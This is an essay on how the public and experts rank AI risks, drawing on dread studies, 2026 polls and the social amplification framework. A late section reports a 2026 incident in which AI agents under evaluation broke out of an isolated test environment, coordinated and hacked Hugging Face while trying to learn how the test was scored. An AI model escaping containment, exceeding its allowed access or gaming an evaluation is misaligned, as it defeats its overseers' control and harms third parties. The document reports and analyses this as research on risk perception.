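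Kieslich and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis that needs further study, that people object to the loss of human autonomy. If they are right, people might worry about losing control even when AI works exactly as intended. That would make it hard to sort public fears about "control" into kinds of risk. Someone who says that AI is getting out of control might mean a machine that resists being switched off (misalignment) or a bank that lets software make its decisions (a structural risk).

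The scale improved on an earlier American one, which Liang and Lee published in 2017. According to Kieslich and colleagues, the earlier scale combined four questions into one score for fear of robots and AI. One question was about robots that make their own decisions and another was about robots that replace workers, so two people could get the same score even if one was worried about something like misalignment and the other about unemployment.

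The 2020 averages are a poor guide to current opinion, because 82 per cent of the panel had the highest German school qualification and most people had not yet used a chatbot. The gap in ratings between AI that advises and AI that decides seems more durable, since the same pattern appeared for medicine in the larger Brauner sample.

### Resistance to self-driving cars

Dread might matter because it makes people reject a technology, so studies of acceptance could also show its influence. Park, Kim and Moon (2025), in *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, analysed a July 2019 survey of 2,000 South Korean adults.

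Their measure of perceived risk comes closer to dread than Brauner's does. Participants rated how much they agreed that a future dominated by AI robots would be a disaster for humanity, and that intelligent robots can be daunting. The researchers also asked about benefits, trust, knowledge, and how positive or negative people's image of robots was. Finally, they asked people how they would feel about self-driving taxis if they were taxi drivers.

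Perceived risk had very little to do with acceptance. The researchers used standardised weights, which show how much acceptance changes, in comparable units, when one factor rises and the others stay the same. After they allowed for age, gender, income and education, the weights were:

- feelings about self-driving taxis, as an imagined taxi driver: 0.28
- positive image of robots: 0.27
- perceived benefit: 0.20
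- perceived risk: −0.05

Trust and knowledge had no clear effect. Resistance came mainly from a poor image of robots, seeing little benefit in them, and a negative reaction to self-driving taxis when people put themselves in a driver's place. The importance of image fits the affect heuristic.

Three features of the survey probably made risk look less important than it is. The risk questions were about AI robots in general, while the acceptance questions were about cars, and a person can worry about the future of humanity and still want a car that parks itself. Answers to the two risk questions were also not closely correlated, so they measured risk imprecisely, which tends to weaken its apparent effect. The taxi question partly measures whether people like self-driving vehicles, so it was bound to predict acceptance well.

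On a scale from 1 to 11, people's average acceptance of self-driving cars was 7.3, on the positive side. When people imagined that they drove a taxi for a living, the average was 5.2, on the negative side. The two questions were worded differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but thinking about a threatened livelihood seems to have affected people more than thinking about a robot disaster. Job loss is a structural risk that scores low on dread, so a ranking of AI risks based on dread alone would miss this reaction.

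### Missing dread scores

Participants in these studies did not rate misuse, misalignment and structural risk separately on the dread and unknown scales. The Basel Risk Norms come closest, with all nine psychometric scales and items for both "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear energy". Readers could in principle compare the two for dread, control and novelty, but in their article Hussain and colleagues analyse the collection as a whole and do not discuss how AI compares with nuclear energy.

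Such a comparison would help test whether people dread AI as they dread nuclear power, but it would not show which AI risk they dread. Participants saw only the words "artificial intelligence", and one scale asked whether death from this risk is immediate or delayed, so they had to think of some way AI might kill people. One person may have pictured a car crash and another a war between humans and machines. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings in October 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT, so the ratings could now serve only as a baseline for measuring change.

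The Brauner study has no separate dread scores, so the public's ranking of criminal misuse above loss of control has several possible explanations. People may have imagined deadly crimes and found them more frightening. The familiarity of crime may have raised its perceived risk, as in Fox-Glassman and Weber's equation. Or people may have thought criminal misuse more likely, since they rated its likelihood at 67.7 and that of loss of control at 18.1. Likelihood had no significant correlation with perceived risk across all 71 scenarios, but many of those were welcome developments, which can be likely without being worrying, so this result is weak evidence about the harmful scenarios.

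It is also too early to say whether misalignment belongs beside nuclear power on the map of dread and unknown risk, because the ratings that put it there in the power-grid example were invented. Real ratings might show that people dread misalignment less because they do not believe in it, as the low score for the destruction of humanity suggests, or that some versions of it frighten people far more than others.

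A better study would have the same people rate several scenarios of each kind on all nine scales, then choose which ones the government should address first. Each kind would need both mild and deadly scenarios, such as voice fraud and an engineered virus for misuse. The researchers could then check whether each participant chose the scenarios they had rated highest on dread.

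## Which AI risks people put first in polls

The most direct comparison of public concern about misuse and misalignment comes from Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll. In it, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2 per cent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

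In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Only 33 per cent chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40 per cent were concerned about human survival but did not choose agents. These results are compatible because one question measured how concerned people were and the other measured which risk they put first.

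The survival question, too, covers more than misalignment. Max Roser of Our World in Data quotes its wording in a comparison of polls: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone thinking of terrorists using AI to design a virus could truthfully answer "very concerned".

Both options in Quinnipiac's choice question mention harm to humanity, which makes it a fairer comparison than most between AI risks. But the question measured only how many people leaned each way, not how strongly. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to do harm. More Americans did choose misuse, but many of them may have found it only slightly more worrying than autonomous agents.

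### Jobs, human control and pace

The AP-NORC poll from the same month asked 2,140 adults about the government's priorities. It ran from 24 to 28 September, by interview and online questionnaire, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Human control and protecting workers practically tied for first, with about eight in ten adults giving each high importance. Ortutay and Sanders report that most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

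Human control and jobs tied in the poll, but any one person may worry more about one than the other. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, which he said people relate to, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading. If he had rated both dangers as extremely important, his answers would not have shown that he put jobs first.

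Poll results on the pace of AI development are fairly consistent. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September poll, likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Most of them also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. That result again measures level of concern, so it doesn't conflict with only a minority choosing autonomous agents in Quinnipiac's poll.

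People's support for slower AI development is weak evidence of which risk they have in mind. They might want to save clerical jobs, give engineers time to test a system, or let the police catch up with fraudsters. More than nine in ten people in Quinnipiac's poll thought it important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Fear of any of the three kinds of risk could explain those answers.

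Two 2026 polls found that most respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the results differed by age. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, seven in ten Americans expected fewer jobs, and Generation Z was the most pessimistic. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, younger people were less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs. The samples may explain the difference, since Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers and YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take part. The pollsters may also have worded the question or grouped ages differently. People can also expect job losses without worrying about them, as a retired person might.

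### High risk or high concern

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which people rated the risk of several possible consequences of AI on the same scale. The table shows the percentage who saw a "high risk" of each.

| Possible consequence | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73 | over half | over half | over half |
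| Elimination of many jobs | 65 | over half | over half | over half |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62 | 68 | 63 | 55 |
| Greater economic inequality | 54 | 66 | 57 | 36 |
| Human extinction | 33 | 40 | 34 | 24 |

Human extinction came last in the poll by ABC News and its partners, with less than half the share of computer hacking, while 73 per cent of people in Quinnipiac's poll were concerned about human survival. ABC News and its partners asked how high the risk was, which many people probably took as a question about probability. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and even a small chance of extinction could reasonably concern anyone. The gap is also smaller for the strongest answers, with 38 per cent very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll and 33 per cent seeing a high risk in the ABC poll.

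Democrats and Republicans ranked the last three items in the same order, but with very different gaps between them. Inequality trailed the loss of people's ability to make their own decisions by two points among Democrats and by 19 among Republicans. In these results, party affects which structural risks seem large more than whether people see any.

The top item, "AI hacking secure computer systems," is hard to classify because it covers both misuse, such as criminals using AI to break into a bank's computers, and misalignment, such as an AI agent breaking in against its makers' wishes. It also describes AI as the hacker, the kind of wording that Hou and colleagues count as anthropomorphic. Asking about "criminals using AI to hack" might produce a different percentage, and the result would be easier to interpret.

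In the same poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. Brauner and colleagues had found almost no difference between ratings of personal and social risk in Germany, so people may separate the two more readily when a pollster asks about AI in general than when they rate a series of specific scenarios.

### How answer options change the result

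The answers a poll allows can affect its results as much as its wording can. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys of people's general opinion of AI, only some of which offered a middle answer.

In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI would do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and offered no middle answer. Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The Pew Research Center asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, and also offered a middle answer.

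| Pollster, 2026 | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 34% | not offered | 55% |
| Gallup, May | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Pew, June | 9% | 37% | 52% |

When a poll offers a middle answer, people with a mildly good opinion of AI seem much more likely to choose it than people with a bad one. Gallup's positive share is 25 points below Quinnipiac's, about three-quarters lower, while its negative share is 16 points lower, less than a third. Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about AI's overall effect, so the answer options may not explain the whole difference. Pessimists outnumber optimists by about 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's poll and by more than 4 to 1 in Gallup's. Roser's conclusion that more Americans are negative than positive holds in all five surveys, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the format.

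Middle answers don't always draw so many people. In the AP-NORC poll's question about pace, 64 per cent answered "too fast", although everyone was offered "about right".

The same problem affects Quinnipiac's question about misuse and autonomous agents, which had no "both equally" option. People who found the two equally worrying had to pick one or decline to answer. Misuse led by 19 points, and a middle option would erase that lead only if it drew 19 points more from misuse than from agents. That seems unlikely, but Gallup's result shows that a middle option can draw unevenly from the two sides.

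ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked a random half of their 2,545 participants, about 1,270 adults, which party they trusted to do a better job on AI. The Democrats got 26 per cent and the Republicans 19 per cent, but 49 per cent answered "neither", a larger share than for any other issue in the question, including inflation, crime and healthcare. A poll that forced a choice between the two parties might have shown a Democratic lead on AI and missed that about half of respondents trusted neither.

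Poll results also depend on who answers. Roser left out polls based on opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, because he thinks they are prone to serious bias. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and found 3 per cent. By that standard, the CBS News/YouGov results are weaker evidence about exact percentages than the Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and ABC results are.

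### Sixteen concerns and one general worry

National polls usually cover four or five AI risks. Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey with a much longer list, which Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The 403 American participants, recruited through the organisation's own platform, rated 16 concerns from "not at all concerned" (0) to "extremely concerned" (4). The table ranks the concerns by average rating. Its right-hand column sorts them into misuse, misalignment and structural risk, but the fit is only rough because Travis M. did not use these categories.

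| Rank | Concern | Closest kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes | Misuse |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals | Misuse |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misuse or structural |
| 4 | Elimination of jobs | Structural |
| 5 | Concentration of power | Structural |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons | Could be any of the three |
| 7 | Ceding more and more control to AI | Structural |
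| 8 | Ideological bias | Unclear |
| 9 | Plagiarism of human work | Unclear |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination | Structural |
| 11 | Inequality | Structural |
| 12 | People using AI secretly | Misuse |
| 13 | Superintelligence | Misalignment |
| 14 | Low-quality AI content | Structural |
| 15 | Relationships with AI | Unclear |
| 16 | Suffering of AI systems | None |

People rated the top three concerns clearly higher than the bottom twelve. Only job losses, in fourth place, overlapped with the top three once Travis M. allowed for sampling error. Many neighbouring concerns further down also overlapped, so small differences in rank, such as bias at 10th and inequality at 11th, mean little. Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

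Misuse ranked above misalignment, as in Quinnipiac's poll. But the two lowest-ranked concerns with a clear link to advanced AI were defined in ways that could raise doubt. The definition of superintelligence began with "the hypothetical scenario", and the definition of AI suffering depended on whether AI systems "possess sentient-like qualities". The descriptions of scams and job losses had no such qualifiers. Superintelligence may have ranked low partly because its definition called it hypothetical.

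People who rated one of the 16 concerns higher also tended to rate the others higher. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. These two results are nearly the same piece of evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI, although Travis M. treats them as separate. If every pair of the 16 concerns had a correlation of exactly 0.48, the largest factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or about 51 per cent of the variation.

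If people who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about the others too, a high rating for one risk may not mean they put it first. Suppose Ana rates job losses 4 and superintelligence 3, while Ben rates them 1 and 2. Ana worries more about superintelligence than Ben does, but only Ben rates it above job losses. To find out who prioritises superintelligence, a researcher should first subtract each person's average rating across all the concerns. Otherwise the results will mostly identify people who worry about AI in general.

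The factor might reflect a real feeling about AI, as the affect heuristic would suggest, or some people's habit of giving high ratings whatever the question. A researcher could separate the two by asking the same people about unrelated dangers, such as floods or food poisoning. People with that habit would rate those highly as well.

Neither politics nor self-rated knowledge of AI predicted overall concern. Women and people who considered themselves spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all the personal characteristics Travis M. tested explained only 8 per cent of the variation. Conservatives were a little less concerned about inequality and discrimination, which fits the party gap over inequality in the ABC poll a year later.

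Clearer Thinking also ran a small experiment in which half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half read the definition plus a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence raised the possibility of "the end of all life on earth". People who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Travis M. finds this reassuring because it suggests that researchers can describe risks in detail without distorting the answers.

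The result is only weakly reassuring. If the estimated gain of 0.14 is compatible with no effect, it is equally compatible with a true gain of 0.28. The figure also describes the overall level of concern. Longer descriptions might have changed the order of concerns, by raising some and lowering others, without changing the average much.

### What experts put first

Saeri and colleagues surveyed their 272 experts with the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The risks that the experts most often put among their top three for 2025 to 2030 were:

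- weapons and cyberattacks: 26.8 per cent
- centralisation of power: 23.5 per cent
- disinformation and influence: 22.1 per cent
- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a common picture of the facts: 21.6 per cent
- dangerous capabilities: 21.6 per cent

If the experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5 per cent of them would have chosen each one, and even the most popular risk got only about twice that share. The order also depends on how the researchers divided the list. Weapons and cyberattacks is one item that covers everything from malware to biological weapons, while disinformation and the loss of consensus reality are separate items that many people would group together. Between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent of the experts must have chosen at least one of those two, so a single item about truth and deception could easily have come first, as misinformation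 did among Clearer Thinking's participants.

Experts' and the public's priorities are more alike than their top answers suggest. Both groups put misuse first and ranked false information and concentrated power high. They differ most clearly over weapons and cyberattacks, but Clearer Thinking's list had no item for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Hacking came first in the ABC poll, which did include it.

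Misalignment is harder to place in the experts' list because it overlaps with "dangerous capabilities", which include an AI system's ability to deceive people, design weapons or copy itself to other computers. Saeri and colleagues say the harm from these capabilities could come from criminals, misaligned systems or plain failures. Experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Experts gave misalignment itself about a 17 per cent chance, or 9 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

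Even with those precautions, experts gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. One was dangerous capabilities and another was weapons and cyberattacks. The other three were structural: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralisation of power. One expert explained that the companies building AI are often in the best position to profit from it, which reinforces their power. But experts estimated that precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from another structural risk, the race between developers, from about 17 to 7 per cent.

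### Structural risks as an answer

Pollsters do ask about structural risks other than job losses, but mostly by having people rate each risk rather than choose among several. The ABC poll included inequality and the loss of people's ability to make their own decisions, and the AP-NORC poll included environmental harm. Clearer Thinking's poll covered the widest range of these risks, and in it concentration of power ranked fifth and the ceding of control seventh.

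Quinnipiac's choice question had no option for structural risks, such as a few companies controlling the economy. Someone who worried most about that had to pick misuse, autonomous agents or no opinion. "AI being used by humans to do harm" would probably have seemed closest, since those companies have human owners. Some of the 52 per cent who chose misuse may therefore have been most worried about structural risks. Such concerns seem common, since 74 per cent in the same poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

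CBS News (2026) came close to asking about concentrated power in its May poll, which asked whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to achieve various ends. Of the adults surveyed, 78 per cent said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share said they were trying to replace human workers. Smaller majorities said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances (71 per cent) or to make tasks easier for people (68 per cent). The result shows that most Americans think AI companies want power, but not how much this worries them.

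These public polls leave out the structural risk closest to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's original idea, a race that pushes everybody into taking more risk. The AP-NORC poll mentioned competition with other countries only as a possible goal of government policy. Saeri and colleagues' experts, by contrast, rated competition between developers or states as one of the most severe risks. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, did object to the race itself, saying she could not see why Americans had to do something just because the Chinese were doing it. A pollster could turn her objection into an answer option that blamed competition between countries and companies, and see how many people chose it over misuse and autonomous agents.

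### Why people answer as they do

Human extinction came last in the ABC poll. In Clearer Thinking's survey, autonomous weapons ranked 6th and superintelligence 13th, behind scams and misinformation. If dread alone decided what people put first, extinction and autonomous weapons should lead these lists. The order fits Fox-Glassman and Weber's equation better, because people understand scams well and the equation gives higher perceived risk to familiar dangers. It also fits a simpler explanation, that scams are happening now and people think extinction is unlikely.

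The polls don't show which of these explanations is right because the pollsters did not ask how dreaded, familiar or likely each danger seemed. The results don't rule out dread either. Someone might have chosen misuse in Quinnipiac's poll after picturing a terrorist with a biological weapon, which is as dreadful as a rogue machine. Another person might have chosen it because blaming people made more sense to them than blaming software.

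News may also have affected the answers. Quinnipiac published its September poll after a wave of warnings about rogue AI agents, and those warnings may have raised concern about human survival without moving autonomous agents into first place. A single poll can't show whether they did, because it has no comparison group of people who missed the news.

The effect of framing is just as hard to isolate, because everyone in the poll heard the same phrase, "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity", which describes software as acting on its own. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos already put some questions to only a random half of their sample, and pollsters could use this technique to test the effect. They could ask one half to choose between criminals and "autonomous AI agents", and the other half between criminals and "faulty AI software". Each half would have about 1,270 people and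 a margin of error of 2.8 points, so a difference of about four points or more would be unlikely to be due to chance.

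## How news and events raise or lower concern

Ratings and polls measure opinion at one moment. Between polls, people hear about AI from journalists, scientists, friends and social media, any of which can make a danger seem larger or smaller. The best-known account of how this happens is the **social amplification framework**, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. Their co-author Paul Slovic also helped found the psychometric model.

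Some hazards that technical experts consider minor cause great alarm and economic damage. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, led to stricter regulation and less use of reactors around the world.

### From an event to its consequences

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of a new danger. Most people learn about it from what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, which include scientists, public agencies, the news media, campaign groups and friends. Each station picks out part of the information, interprets it and passes on a new message.

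This filtering can begin with the experts. In 1984, when Americans were anxious about chemicals in food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused on those two routes when it assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide, although it knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of the chemical into the air. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water, but not from the air.

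Four features of the information people receive about a hazard can raise concern. A large volume of coverage keeps the danger in people's minds, even if the coverage is balanced. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic details make the hazard memorable, as when reporters at Three Mile Island warned that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor. Words can also evoke images, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy. The *Terminator* films probably supply such images for AI.

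People then treat the event as a signal of what may come next. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains, but a small accident in an unfamiliar system can suggest that nobody has it under control. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of officials resigning on grounds of conscience, which may lead people to conclude that managers are hiding the risks. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a close parallel from September 2026, when a researcher left the AI company Anthropic over concerns that the technology could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

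The last step is secondary effects, which include lawsuits, new regulations, higher insurance costs, lost sales and lower trust in institutions. These effects can reach well beyond the people responsible. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 per cent. Secondary effects can also increase the original danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of running a reactor.

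Distrust can also spread from one technology to another. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of later research, describes workshops in which British participants discussed ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Many were suspicious because of an earlier controversy over fracking for gas, and a common complaint was "but they told us it was safe". An accident with one company's AI system could make people distrust the whole industry.

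### Dangers that draw little concern

Stations can also weaken a signal, which Kasperson and colleagues call **attenuation**. Their 1988 examples included smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Scientists had documented all three dangers well, but the public showed little interest. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody can worry about every hazard, but it can delay protection. According to the 2022 review, Americans reacted little to growing signs of opioid addiction before 2011, and this allowed the problem to become a national emergency.

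Slow structural harms seem especially likely to go unnoticed. If a region loses its clerical jobs over ten years, there may be no single day when the loss becomes news. According to earlier research summarised by Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, dramatic events tend to get intense coverage that soon drops off, while coverage of continuing risks rises and falls.

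The 2022 review also covers research on why people underestimate systemic risks, which spread through connected systems such as economies. These risks feel distant, their causes and effects are ambiguous, and people distrust the scientific assessments of them. These reasons could all apply to the race between AI developers or the gradual weakening of institutions.

A risk can also lose attention because of an unrelated event. Bryce and colleagues analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 displaced news about other risks.

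But people do worry about some structural risks. In the ABC poll, about two-thirds of American adults saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Most people can easily imagine losing a job, and many have a personal stake. The race between developers is a better candidate for attenuation, and the public polls leave it out. Pollsters act as stations too, since a risk they leave out can't appear in headlines about what the public fears.

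### Amplified compared with what?

Calling a risk amplified or attenuated seems to require knowing how much concern it deserves. The sociologists Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised this objection in 1988, soon after the framework appeared. Rayner argued that the framework treats expert opinion as the correct signal and everyone else's as a distortion.

In *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute blog post about the framework, a researcher describes a partner, a statistician, who understands the odds of a plane crash better than the researcher does but is more nervous about flying. The partner may be exaggerating the danger, or the researcher may be underestimating it, and the framework has no scale for deciding which. The post also warns that the framework's labels are political, because calling a concern "amplified" discredits the people who hold it and calling a risk "attenuated"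 is a way to demand more action.

Kasperson and colleagues anticipated part of this in 1988, when they wrote that there is no "true" risk for society to distort, because society's response helps determine how large a risk is. But they also presented the framework as an explanation of why risks that experts consider minor cause so much alarm, which uses expert opinion as the baseline.

Jerry Busby and Dominic Duckett suggest giving up the baseline and instead studying how people with different views of a risk judge one another's reactions. An AI company might think campaigners exaggerate the risk of extinction, while the campaigners think the company plays it down. A researcher could describe this dispute without taking a side. This makes the framework more consistent, but researchers who adopt it can no longer say whether the public worries too much or too little, which is often what people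 want to know.

The objection is especially strong for AI, because experts disagree about how to rank the risks. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has said there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a decade. Current concern about extinction is probably too low if he is right, and probably too high if the true chance is one in a million.

Researchers can still measure unusual attention. Bryce and colleagues identified 14 events that stood out from the general risk news in their categories, such as health or technology. Their method can show that an event got far more coverage than usual, but not whether it deserved that much.

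The framework also fits almost any result, because researchers can say the stations amplified the risk if concern rises after an accident and attenuated it if concern doesn't rise. The 2022 review accepts that the framework is not a predictive theory and recommends it mainly for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. To learn anything about AI from it, researchers need to measure what the stations pass on and how people respond.

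### What the news covers and what people discuss

Public warnings can draw attention to a risk even when no accident has happened. In tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018, people mostly linked the risk of AI with human extinction. The theme became popular after the last quarter of 2014, following warnings from prominent figures such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said in December 2014 that AI could end mankind. The effects included new research institutes and companies, so secondary effects need not be harmful. But Twitter users are not typical of the public, and people who tweet about a warning may not be worried by it.

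News coverage is much more varied. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed English-language articles from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find 36,793 descriptions of harm from AI in 12,385 articles and sort them into seven categories. When they compared its sorting with their own on 300 examples, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for accuracy.

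The table shows the percentage of each country's articles that covered the three most prominent categories. One article could cover several.

| Harm covered | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3 | 36.8 | 34.5 | 44.6 | 28.9 | 25.1 |
| Malicious use | 31.1 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2 | 21.2 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 | 25.9 |

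Structural harms led coverage in the United States and South Africa, while misuse led in the other four countries. This is some evidence against the idea that slow structural harms get little coverage. But the category includes inequality, cultural change and environmental damage, so a narrower risk such as the race between developers could still get almost no coverage.

Coverage also varied with the political leaning of American outlets. Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use in 43.1 per cent of their articles and socioeconomic harm in 25.7 per cent. Left-leaning outlets covered the two about equally, at 36.2 and 36.7 per cent.

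Left- and right-leaning outlets could raise opposite concerns within the same category. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government might use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets warned that AI could promote far-right views on social media. On system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, and right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues gave these as examples and did not count how often each theme appeared.

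The researchers could collect only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing articles. Subscribers to major newspapers may read coverage quite different from this sample.

The least covered category, mentioned in only 9.3 per cent of articles, was harm from people's own use of AI, such as relying on it too much or losing the ability to make decisions. Two years later, most Americans in the ABC poll saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI. Coverage may have changed since then, but people can also worry about something seldom in the news, perhaps because they notice it in themselves or their children.

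Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, compared news coverage of generative AI in South Korea with readers' reactions. They collected 56,468 articles published on the web portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024, and up to ten of the most-liked comments on each, for a total of 68,393 comments. That is barely more than one comment per article, so the comments probably come from a small share of the articles.

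Neither the articles nor the comments were mainly about risk. The largest topics in the articles were business services, robots and semiconductor companies, while the largest in the comments were share trading and smartphones. To find the risks, Kim and Jung converted the topics and the definitions of 22 risks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scored how similar each topic was to each risk.

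| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of information (0.482) |

"Misuse" in this list means plagiarism and cheating, which is much milder than using AI to hurt people. "Governance" includes problems with human control over AI, so it is the category closest to misalignment.

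Kim and Jung conclude that the news media had only a limited effect on which risks the public discussed. Cybersecurity ranked first in the articles but was not among the top five risks in the comments, which included jobs instead. The scores used for these rankings measure similarity of meaning rather than worry, so an article advertising security software could score high for cybersecurity without alarming anyone. The comment scores also differ very little from one another. The researchers did not test whether comments changed after particular articles, so the result is weak evidence for or against media influence.

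### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models had caused it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The AI agents had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This was misalignment, since the agents pursued a goal their makers did not intend.

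Early reports described the event in very different language. Cameron (2026) wrote in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement", while PYMNTS reported in its headline that OpenAI models had breached Hugging Face during an evaluation. Both present the models as the actors, but Cameron's version has much more of the drama that Kasperson and colleagues expect to raise concern.

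About a month later, coverage turned to the company. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Blame shifted similarly from the machine to its makers after the Uber crash.

The framework predicts that an event like the break-in will have a high signal value. In one of the 1988 examples, people hear that chemicals have leaked from a hazardous waste site and may conclude that the managers are not in control. The escape of agents from a test suggests much the same thing, particularly as neither company noticed at first. OpenAI made the signal explicit by calling the incident a "warning shot", as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*, an article for *Infosecurity Magazine*.

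The secondary effects included a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A state cannot sue an AI agent, so the lawsuit has to be about what the company did. The case could also start another round of news coverage, focused more on negligence than on rogue machines.

Other developments are harder to attribute to the break-in. By September, major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. They may have been reacting to the break-in, to warnings from their own researchers or to pressure from politicians. The framework can help trace possible links between these events, but it can't show what would have happened without the break-in.

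### Polls before and after

Polls taken around the break-in give mixed results. The table also includes a longer comparison from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

| Question | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
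| YouGov, liberals: concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives: same question | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

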